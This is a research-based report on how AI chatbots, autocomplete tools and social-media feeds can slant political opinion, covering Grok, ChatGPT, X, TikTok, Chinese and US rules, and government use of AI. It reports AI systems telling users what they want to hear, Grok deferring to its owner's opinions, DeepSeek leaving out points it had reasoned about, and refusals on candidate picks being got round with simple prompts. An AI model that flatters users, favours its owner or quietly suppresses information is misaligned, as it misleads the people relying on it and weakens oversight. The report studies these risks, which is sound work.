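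Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University extended this work to political issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an early version of their study, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the final version in March 2026. Participants' attitudes moved about half a point towards the assistant's side on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That would be 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, in the same range as the effect of chatbots instructed to persuade, although the issues and comparison groups differ.

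Scientific American reports that the shift also occurred among people who used none of the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with such assistants, offers a possible explanation. It describes writers moving from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the ones on the screen. Someone who rejects a suggestion about the death penalty has still spent time considering its argument instead of looking for their own.

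People can adopt an AI's bias even when it gives no argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. When the algorithm gave a different answer, participants changed theirs about 33% of the time.

Most participants in the Cornell experiments did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their views had changed. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither message significantly reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team because both methods had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. The messages resembled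 those in real AI products, according to a passage of the study quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*.

General warnings also failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on open persuasion, where only warnings of a specific partisan lean helped. A small notice that AI can be biased therefore probably does little, since users can't learn from it what to correct for.

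### Chatbots compared with citizen deliberation

The researchers in these experiments deliberately slanted the assistants. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (*DeliberationBench*, 2026) instead studied six widely used models with only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. They also wanted a way to tell whether any influence was harmful, since a user who changes their mind after learning how a policy works has arguably benefited.

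Their standard was the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. If chatbots move opinions in the same direction as this process, that is some reason to think their influence is legitimate, whichever party it helps.

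The experiment covered 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls. Of 4,088 participants, about three quarters discussed a set of proposals with a chatbot, while the rest talked with one about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of the people who discussed proposals said the chatbot had changed their views. On questions about American politics, answers moved an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts movement in both directions, so it doesn't measure how far the chatbots pushed people to one side. The overall shifts were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers told models to persuade.

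Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with chatbots, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern. The deliberative polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, but the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, though they did not test this explanation.

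The six models differed very little in their effect on opinions, although users rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that one company's product is pulling its users in its own direction, but comparing the models would not reveal a slant that they all share. More than half of the 65 proposals also concerned how chatbots themselves should behave, so the test covered ordinary politics less broadly than that number suggests.

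A model could also match the deliberative polls on most issues but be slanted on the one its owner cares about. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially concerned by a divergence that benefits the model's developer.

### ChatGPT before and after the midterms

An audit that uses a fresh account misses any way the chatbot adapts to its user. To see what answers voters received, researchers at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) used people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension submitted the same set of election questions through each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

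ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers repeated the questions to measure how much answers differ by chance. They could then check whether switching memory on or off made a larger difference. They had two language models from different companies rate each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without indicating which answers had used memory.

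With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The SD measures the spread of the answers' slant, not of people's opinions. Compared with the matching answers given without memory, 19% were at least one point closer to the user's side and 14% were at least one point further from it. Most users would therefore not notice a difference. The answers' tone and the political leaning of the websites they cited stayed the same, so the researchers attribute the shift to what the answers emphasised. For example, the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%.

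ChatGPT almost never told these users how to vote. When the researchers asked it questions such as whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most, it gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers.

Princeton CITP repeated the study with 167 users between 11 and 14 November, asking whom people should have voted for. Of the 616 answers, 34 (5.5%) contained a recommendation, mostly for Democrats. Memory made no difference, with 17 recommendations when it was on and 17 when it was off. The shift towards the user's party was slightly smaller than before, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could be due to chance.

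ChatGPT's sources changed more than its slant did. Before the election, 78% of its answers to voting-advice questions cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose information OpenAI had built into the product for the midterms. A week after the election, none cited it. The researchers don't know whether the new recommendations resulted from the loss of this source, the date, or the past tense of the questions.

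The second audit also found a lean that did not depend on the user's party and was roughly ten times as large as the effect of memory. On news questions that the researchers asked in both periods, the average rating was about 0.9 points on the Democratic side each time. This lean is hard to interpret because the raters were AI models that may have been slanted themselves, and an accurate answer about an unpopular policy can look unfavourable to the party in power.

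#### When users explain their views

Recommendations were much more common in a Yale University study from October 2026, which let people talk with a chatbot in their own way. The study involved about 2,500 adults who used chatbots at least weekly, and 36% of them asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, when users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok recommended a candidate at all regularly, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

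The Princeton questions mentioned at most one priority, and each exchange ended after one reply, which probably explains most of the difference. Voters who talk at length are therefore much more likely to get a recommendation than the Princeton figures suggest. The Yale researchers did not measure whether these recommendations were accurate or biased, but they pointed out that a chatbot's follow-up questions affect what users reveal, and so which candidate seems to fit. A chatbot that asks about immigration first could lead a voter to a different result than one that asks about healthcare first.

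### Forcing a model to name a candidate

In October 2026, Tapan Parikh, a Cornell professor who leads the design studio Convovo, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and demanded one name without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

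These percentages measure how consistent each model's preference was, not how strong it was. A model that slightly favoured one party in every race would choose that party 100% of the time if it always had to name a favourite. In an ordinary answer, the same preference might affect only a few words.

The two models also searched differently. GPT looked more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts or pages on X in 41%, while GPT relied on sources such as Wikipedia, the Associated Press and Reddit. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican opponent.

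Parikh then repeated 30 races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already in the model, while Grok's came from its search terms and sources. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 30 races, but it suggests that two products can produce equally lopsided results for different reasons.

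The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok refused to answer the same question. Parikh had used the programming interface, where safeguards can differ, and OpenAI objected that his test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely the same choices. The safeguards seem to hide the models' preferences without removing them, and a company that builds its own voting guide through the programming interface might not get those safeguards.

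Even through the interface, researchers can't test the model by itself. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Those tokens may have been harmless technical instructions, but outsiders can't check.

### Three sources of slant

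A chatbot's answers can be slanted because it adapts to the user, because of the text it learns from or retrieves, or because its owner chose the slant. Only the last is a deliberate use of control. The first two matter here because an owner could also use them on purpose.

Users often want a chatbot to adapt to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who hoped to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another candidate, Nithya Raman. This kind of slant gives neither party much overall advantage, since Democrats and Republicans each get answers closer to their own side, but it may make both more certain. It would become a partisan tool if a chatbot's owner switched it on only for one party's supporters, or used the chatbot's memory to discourage the other party's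 supporters. Auditors can detect the slant by asking the same question with memory on and off, as the Princeton team did.

Training data can slant an AI system's answers towards the views of someone who has no control over the system. A study in *Nature* in May 2026 examined the text that developers use for training. Documents from Chinese state media were more than ten times as common in it as documents from the Chinese Wikipedia, according to Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*. Models from American companies, including ChatGPT and Claude, gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, especially when the researchers asked in Chinese. Asking the same question in several languages can expose this kind of slant. An owner could create a similar slant by adding or removing sources.

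Some slants are side effects of rules with another purpose. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China’s Censorship Is Shaping American AI* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III, but refused to write them against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand, citing safety concerns. People in China and Thailand can go to prison for such criticism, so the rule may protect users, but it also gives authoritarian leaders an advantage that elected ones don't get.

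Parikh found that GPT's preference is in the model, but this does not show whether OpenAI chose it, because the preference could come from the training text or from the company's post-training decisions. For Grok, xAI's public instructions and its owner's statements have been better evidence of deliberate changes than tests of the chatbot's answers could be.

An owner who wanted a slant would not need new technology. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers, and instructions could make the answers more neutral. Fisher and colleagues showed, with a few lines of hidden text, that the same kind of instruction can also add a slant. If the training data has already produced a slant that suits the owner, the owner can leave it uncorrected, and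 there is then no instruction for an employee to leak.

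## Have owners and governments tilted feeds and chatbots on purpose?

The instructions that cause a slant are sometimes public. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes system prompts for its chatbot Grok, and the Chinese and American governments have written their demands for AI models into official rules. Most accusations against X and TikTok rest on patterns in what users see, which can arise without anyone intending a slant.

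### What would show intent

Internal documents and admissions are the strongest evidence of intent, because they record what someone decided. They still need checking, since a former employee may have a grudge and an order may have had no effect. Timing is weaker evidence. If an owner's posts reach more people on the day he endorses a candidate, he may have ordered a change, or more people may have wanted to read the endorsement. Comparing his account with similar ones helps distinguish these explanations.

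*Twitter appears to throttle New York Times* (Tani, 2023) reports that engagement with X posts linking to *The New York Times* dropped abruptly in late July 2023. Links to CNN, the *Washington Post* and the BBC showed no such drop, and the *Times* seemed to lose engagement only on X. Readers had therefore probably not tired of news in general or of the *Times*. These comparisons suggest that X did something to the links, but they can't show who ordered it or why.

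### Grok's changes in 2025

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, another employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the passage, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. After this incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

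The next changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the new wording.

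Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. On 11 July the company told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

Some of Grok's answers changed completely during these months.

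| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Can't say without neutral statistics | The left has been associated with more incidents |
| How many genders are there? | Potentially infinite | Two |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |

The last of these is the clearest sign of Musk's own involvement. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that he objected to the first answer and said he would "fix that by morning", and that the new answer matched his well-known worry about birth rates.

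*The New York Times* tested whether the prompts had caused a broader shift by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts produced much of the slant. The test doesn't cover changes xAI may have made through post-training, which a published prompt would not reveal.

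The episode shows that an owner can change a chatbot quickly, but that the change can be imprecise. xAI could reverse an answer in days or even overnight, yet Musk was still complaining in July that Grok was too "woke". An instruction to be politically incorrect applies to every subject, and its effect depends on the text the model was trained on. That may be why an instruction intended to counter liberal bias led Grok to praise Hitler.

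#### Searching for the owner's opinion

Grok 4, released that July, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. Space Daily reports that in a test by the news agency AFP, Grok checked his posts when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it checked the polls and then Musk's posts, and wrote that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with "Elon's vision". Grok did not refer to Musk on most of AFP's questions.

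xAI explained that when someone asked Grok for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows these changes, quotes this explanation and the line xAI added in response, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of Musk's stated beliefs. Anyone could read the new line, but outsiders had to take xAI's word for the cause. If the explanation is right, a chatbot can favour its owner's views without an order to do so, simply because it has information about who owns it.

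### Special treatment for Musk's posts

The strongest evidence that Musk tilted X in his own favour dates from February 2023, a few months after he bought the company, then called Twitter. During the Super Bowl, a post by President Joe Biden got nearly 29 million views and a similar one by Musk got about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, about 80 employees then worked on Musk's lower view count under threat of dismissal. By the next afternoon they had exempted his posts from the feed's usual filters and multiplied their ranking score by 1,000. The company later lowered the multiplier but did not remove it immediately.

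Platformer, a technology newsletter, based its report on interviews with insiders and on internal documents. Musk called it "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. He said that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts, and that his likes and views over six months showed no unusual boost. The reporters stood by their story (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*). Musk had also posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding a bottle to another labelled "Twitter". The picture joked about his tweets flooding feeds but didn't show the cause, although some people took it as an admission.

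By chance, Milli and colleagues were recording people's feeds in the same fortnight. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed those feeds, collected between 11 and 27 February. They counted how many of a politically balanced group of 376 participants would have seen each account in the two kinds of feed.

| Account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
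|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 people | 179 people |
| President of the United States | 74 | 68 |
| *The New York Times* | 56 | 23 |

The algorithm almost doubled the number of people who saw Musk's posts, while slightly fewer people saw those of the next most visible account. This fits Platformer's report, although an algorithm that rewards engagement might also have favoured such a provocative account without any special rule.

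Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted also gained about 4 extra people for every 1,000 users. He had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, roughly twice as many as expected if he had chosen without regard to politics, and with only 28 left-leaning ones, about half the expected number. Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage after adjusting for Musk's attention, how provocative an account's posts were and its verification status. They conclude that the algorithm probably did not reward conservative politics as such. But an owner can favour his allies by giving them attention, so adjusting for Musk's attention also removes part of the influence in question.

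#### The 2024 endorsement

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for a similar boost before the 2024 presidential election. Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. From then until late October, Musk's posts averaged 138% more views than earlier in the year, while views of other prominent political accounts rose by 57%. Relative to those accounts, his views grew by a factor of about 1.5 (2.38 ÷ 1.57).

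The researchers had not picked the date in advance. They used a statistical method that finds where a series of numbers departs from its past average, and it identified the day of the endorsement. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) also reports a second comparison, between five popular accounts from each party, in which Republican posts gained views, but not reposts, relative to Democratic ones from about the same date.

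The timing is hard to interpret because the assassination attempt on Trump and Musk's endorsement of him happened on the same day. Both gave people reasons to read Musk's posts, and he became a leading figure in Trump's campaign soon afterwards. Likes rose even faster than views, for Musk and for the comparison accounts, so people were also more likely to like the posts they saw. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody outside X can tell whether it changed the algorithm. They worked with incomplete data because X had restricted researchers' access, one of the practices for which the European Commission fined it in 2025.

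In a smaller case, the far-right activist Laura Loomer and two other users attacked X's owner, Musk, in December 2024 for supporting skilled-worker visas, and their reach on X then fell sharply. The Independent's *How Laura Loomer and other far-right users saw their X engagements plummet* relays this finding from *The New York Times*. The timing suits Musk's interests, and the three users shared much of his politics, so a general bias in favour of conservatives would not explain the fall. But the finding covers only three accounts, and users who disliked the attacks could have muted or blocked those accounts.

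#### What the published code reveals

X has twice published code from its ranking system. The version released in March 2023 contained labels that marked whether a post came from Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Efstratiou and colleagues think X probably used the labels for testing. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, describes them as preferences that could have affected what users saw.

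The version of its algorithm that X published in January 2026 reveals less about the company's intentions, because an AI model now does most of the ranking. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that the release lacks information about the model's training data and does not seem to include the weights that decide how prominently posts appear. Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs to have his views written into the code, since the model has learned from users' behaviour that anger holds their attention. If so, even X's complete internal documents might contain no order to favour anyone.

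### Before and after Musk bought Twitter

The evidence that Twitter favoured the mainstream right before Musk owned it comes from an experiment by the company itself. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, a study by Twitter's own staff and academics, used this group to measure how far ranking spread posts by members of seven national legislatures between April and August 2020:

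amplification = (chance that a user with ranking sees the posts ÷ chance that a user without ranking sees them) − 1

In Canada, amplification was 43% for the governing Liberals and 167% for the opposition Conservatives. In Britain, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the governing Conservatives. Germany was the only country where the difference between the two main parties could have been due to chance. Yet individual right-wing politicians did not gain more on average than left-wing ones. Party and individual results can differ because a party's combined reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap.

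Many American conservatives believed at the time that Twitter's managers were suppressing them. The measured slant favored conservatives, so the managers probably didn't choose it for political reasons. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit from the 2022 midterms, just before Musk's major changes, found that the algorithm affected the political balance of people's feeds much less than their choice of accounts to follow did. A right-leaning feed on X today is therefore weak evidence of Musk's intentions. These earlier studies contain nothing comparable to the reported multiplier for Musk's own posts.

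Serlin and Yorgason (2026), in *Buying Followers*, asked whether the purchase changed users' opinions. They used surveys by the Pew Research Center that had put the same 145 political questions to 8,362 Americans before and after October 2022, and compared people who had used Twitter daily in 2021 with everyone else:

effect = (change among daily users) − (change among other people)

Classifying people by their use in 2021 matters because the purchase drew conservatives to the site and drove liberals away. Comparing current users would have mixed up changes in people's opinions with changes in who used the site.

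Daily Twitter users became more conservative by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations relative to other people, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. That is less than half of the effect Gauthier and colleagues measured when they switched X's algorithm on, but it lasted up to two years and covers all the survey questions. Serlin and Yorgason found no clear sign that daily users were already becoming more conservative before the purchase, and people who used other social networks but not Twitter mostly showed no similar shift. A separate election survey gave somewhat larger effects.

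The changes also resembled Musk's opinions. Users moved right on race, the fairness of the economic system and the war in Ukraine, but not on climate change, where Musk, who runs an electric car company, is less conservative. On average, they did not move towards the Republican Party. Republicans became more loyal to it, while strong Democrats moved slightly further from it and many liberals left the site.

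The study measures the combined effect of everything that followed the purchase. Musk cut half of the staff, reinstated Trump and several far-right figures, and changed the algorithm. Conservatives also became more active on the site. Musk made some of these decisions openly, such as promising to let Trump return, and the study can't separate their effect from that of a hidden change to the ranking.

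### The 2026 midterms

Musk used both his money and his platform in the congressional elections of November 2026. He spent $445 million on federal races, according to the campaign finance group OpenSecrets (Cyprus Mail, *Musk has little to show for his record spending on Republican campaigns*, 2026). CNBC counted at least $474 million (International Business Times, *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas*, 2026), a tally that also covers state elections (El Cronista, *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican*, 2026). The true total is probably higher, because some political groups do not disclose their donors.

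On X, Musk repeatedly attacked Democratic candidates. He called James Talarico, who was running for the Senate in Texas, "pure evil", and on election day he posted a call to vote Republican that he later deleted, according to the Romanian newspaper Monitorul de Galați (2026). Democrats nevertheless won both chambers of Congress. Of the 43 Republicans Musk backed for the House, 33 had lost by the following day, three had won and seven were in undecided races. Talarico beat Ken Paxton by 55.1% to 43%, although Musk had put more than $200 million into the race.

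Musk's control of X may still have an effect despite this result. Suppose X raised Paxton's vote by 1 percentage point, more than Fox News is thought to have added to the Republican vote in 2000. Without it, he would have got 42% rather than 43%, and lost either way. We can't tell from a single result what would have happened without X's influence. Analysts attribute the Republican losses to rising prices, the war with Iran and Trump's unpopularity, any of which could easily have outweighed an effect of that size.

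Musk's involvement may also have lost the Republicans votes. Talarico compared himself to David fighting Goliath, and a feed full of attacks from the world's richest man could have made the comparison more convincing. Musk's donations are also a poor guide to his influence, since campaigns tend to put more money into races they fear losing. He spent about $290 million in 2024 and Trump won, but that win is as poor a measure of his influence as the Republican defeat two years later.

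Neither the donations nor Musk's public posts show whether X changed its ranking for the election. Finding out would take the company's records of changes to the algorithm, or an experiment that assigned people to different feeds during the campaign.

### China's rules for chatbots

The Chinese government openly requires chatbots offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The requirement is in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, which also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Companies whose products could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator.

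Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, a developer must test a model with at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but may refuse no more than 5% of those on a second list, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model therefore has to discuss some political subjects in a way the authorities accept, and a developer can't pass by blocking them all.

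In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. A model's country of origin made more difference than the language of the question. This suggests that censored Chinese text in the training data does not fully explain the difference, because American models learn from some of the same text.

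A model can also omit information it has. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared the reasoning DeepSeek wrote in response to 646 sensitive prompts with its final answers. Points about government accountability and public protest often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have no sign that anything was missing.

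The state's control is weaker once a company releases a model for others to download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. But most people use chatbots as the operators supply them, and operators in China must follow the rules.

### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these principles, the company may have to pay for the model's removal.

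In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how they trained and tested the model. Suppliers do not have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

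Unlike the Chinese rules, the order does not restrict what chatbots may tell the public. Its purpose is still openly political. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI and names no conservative equivalent. A company could comply by removing a real slant or by adding one that officials like. Companies might also apply the government's preferences to the products they sell to everyone, since maintaining two versions costs more. The order is evidence of what the government wanted, but not that any public chatbot changed as a result. Comparing chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after July 2025 could reveal a change, but it would be hard to separate the order's effect from that of ordinary updates.

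### TikTok under two sets of owners

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, controlled the app's ranking algorithm in the United States until January 2026. American politicians feared that the Chinese government could force the company to promote propaganda or hide criticism, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. When TikTok challenged the law, the US government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The courts upheld the law anyway, partly because of the risk that China would do so.

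Some comparisons suggest a slant. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), by the Network Contagion Research Institute and researchers at Rutgers University, used new accounts to search for subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. On TikTok, videos critical of the Chinese government got more likes and comments than favourable ones but appeared less often in the search results. The researchers did not find this mismatch on the other two platforms. They also found that heavier TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record, although these users may have differed from others before they joined. Differences in who posts on each platform could explain part of the pattern, and the study contains no evidence of an order from Beijing.

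On 22 January 2026 a new company took over TikTok's American operations. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi fund) each own 15% of it, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The new company is responsible for moderating content and for retraining the algorithm on American users' data. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, who had joked that he would make TikTok "100% MAGA" if he could.

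Within days of the takeover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of Trump's immigration raids, and that they could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, which had also disrupted other parts of the service. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation. The timing fitted the critics' suspicion, but technical faults are also most likely during a takeover. A fault would have affected videos regardless of their politics, so a fair test would compare the reach of critical videos with that of similar ones supporting the raids, before, during and after the failure. That is difficult without the company's data. Retraining the algorithm could also change what people see later, even if nobody intended a political result.

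## What could control of AI do inside governments and other institutions?

Whoever controls an AI system used inside an institution could have a large effect on that institution without changing public opinion. In a government, the system may only have to convince one minister, and if it decides cases by itself, it doesn't have to convince anybody. A slanted chatbot, by contrast, has to convince large numbers of voters before it can change an election.

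Officials already use AI widely. In 2024 the Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 uses across federal agencies, according to Schneier and Sanders in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* They think the real number is much higher, partly because many officials can use AI without asking anyone's permission. For example, a Brazilian city councillor used it to write a bill that became law in 2023, and an American federal judge used it to interpret the plain meaning of words in the law.

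Control of AI could distort the work of governments and other institutions in four ways. A model can give slanted advice, or it can carry out one person's instructions across a whole agency. Automation can replace officials who might have refused or reported an improper order. An institution can also come to depend on a supplier that can withdraw or alter the service.

### Advice to decision-makers

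Legislators with few staff have long turned to lobbyists and interest groups for help drafting bills. Schneier and Sanders point out that asking an AI tool is now often just as easy. This could reduce the lobbyists' influence, but some of that influence would pass to whoever controls the tool.

If a ministry asks an AI assistant to compare bids for a new records system, and the assistant's developer is one of the bidders, the assistant could favour that bid without making a false statement, for example by giving most space to the features on which it is strong. A head of government could also have the assistant put their preferred option first in every briefing. Civil servants can slant a briefing too, but they work in different departments and often disagree. An assistant used by all the departments would slant their briefings in the same way.

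In the budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people acting as mayors shifted their spending several percentage points towards the views of a slanted chatbot. Finance officers and political opponents would examine a real mayor's draft budget, so the effect on a real budget could be much smaller. Schneier and Sanders describe officials who chose to use AI, and in none of their examples did a supplier or a leader slant the advice.

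### One instruction for a whole agency

Newly elected leaders often struggle to get a large civil service to do what they want. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI removes much of this difficulty, because an executive can easily change the instructions of a model that does the work. A minister who wants inspectors to go easy on one industry normally has to issue guidance, win over managers and wait while hundreds of inspectors interpret or quietly ignore it. If a model chooses which firms to inspect, a new line in its system prompt can apply to the next case in every office.

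Schneier and Sanders give the example of Ohio, which has spent five years using AI to revise its entire administrative code. The project's leaders describe its purpose as efficiency, since it deletes millions of words of outdated or redundant text. Schneier and Sanders note that the same technology could find and delete every provision that burdens business, or every provision that protects a particular group. This ideological use is hypothetical, and it would be fairly easy to detect because anyone can compare the old code with the new one. But an instruction inside a system that handles tax or benefit cases may never become public.

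Faster obedience can serve voters, who expect the government they elect to carry out its programme and are frustrated when the civil service delays a lawful policy. Schneier and Sanders say people's opinion of such automation will depend on whether they support those in power. The stronger objection concerns orders that are illegal or target opponents, because delaying or refusing those orders is useful.

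### Officials who might refuse

Suppose a minister gives an improper order, and each person who has to carry it out has a 1% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If n people are involved, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

chance of a report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 500 caseworkers, the chance is 99.3%. If five engineers can give the same order to a model, it is 4.9%.

The numbers are invented, and the first result is probably too high, because colleagues with the same boss tend to have the same fears. In the Chinese district of Zhanggong, many civil servants wrote propaganda posts, and this became public only through a leak. A large staff is a safeguard only if some of its members can risk refusing. Where they can, automation removes a check that existed without any law. The loss would matter most in an outright seizure of power, if AI had replaced soldiers as well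 as officials.

### How the effects reach the public

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop. Citizens vote, complain, petition and sue. Institutions use this input to make decisions, then publish the decisions and the reasons for them, so citizens can object and try again. The draft names seven threats to this loop.

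| Threat | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models describe problems in similar ways |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised answers harden the views each user already has |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions arrive faster than officials can read them |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content spreads faster than anyone can check it |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an institution reached a decision |
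| Normative centralisation | Governments adopt the values that developers build into their models |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less, and AI suppliers more |

People can flood an agency with requests without controlling an AI system, or even using one. After the 2020 election, activists sent Maricopa County in Arizona so many requests for public records that it had to divert staff from running elections. But an agency may respond to a flood by having a model sort incoming messages, and whoever sets the sorting rules then decides whose complaints a person reads. Bias in the sorting would be hard for citizens to notice, since they can't tell why a letter went unanswered.

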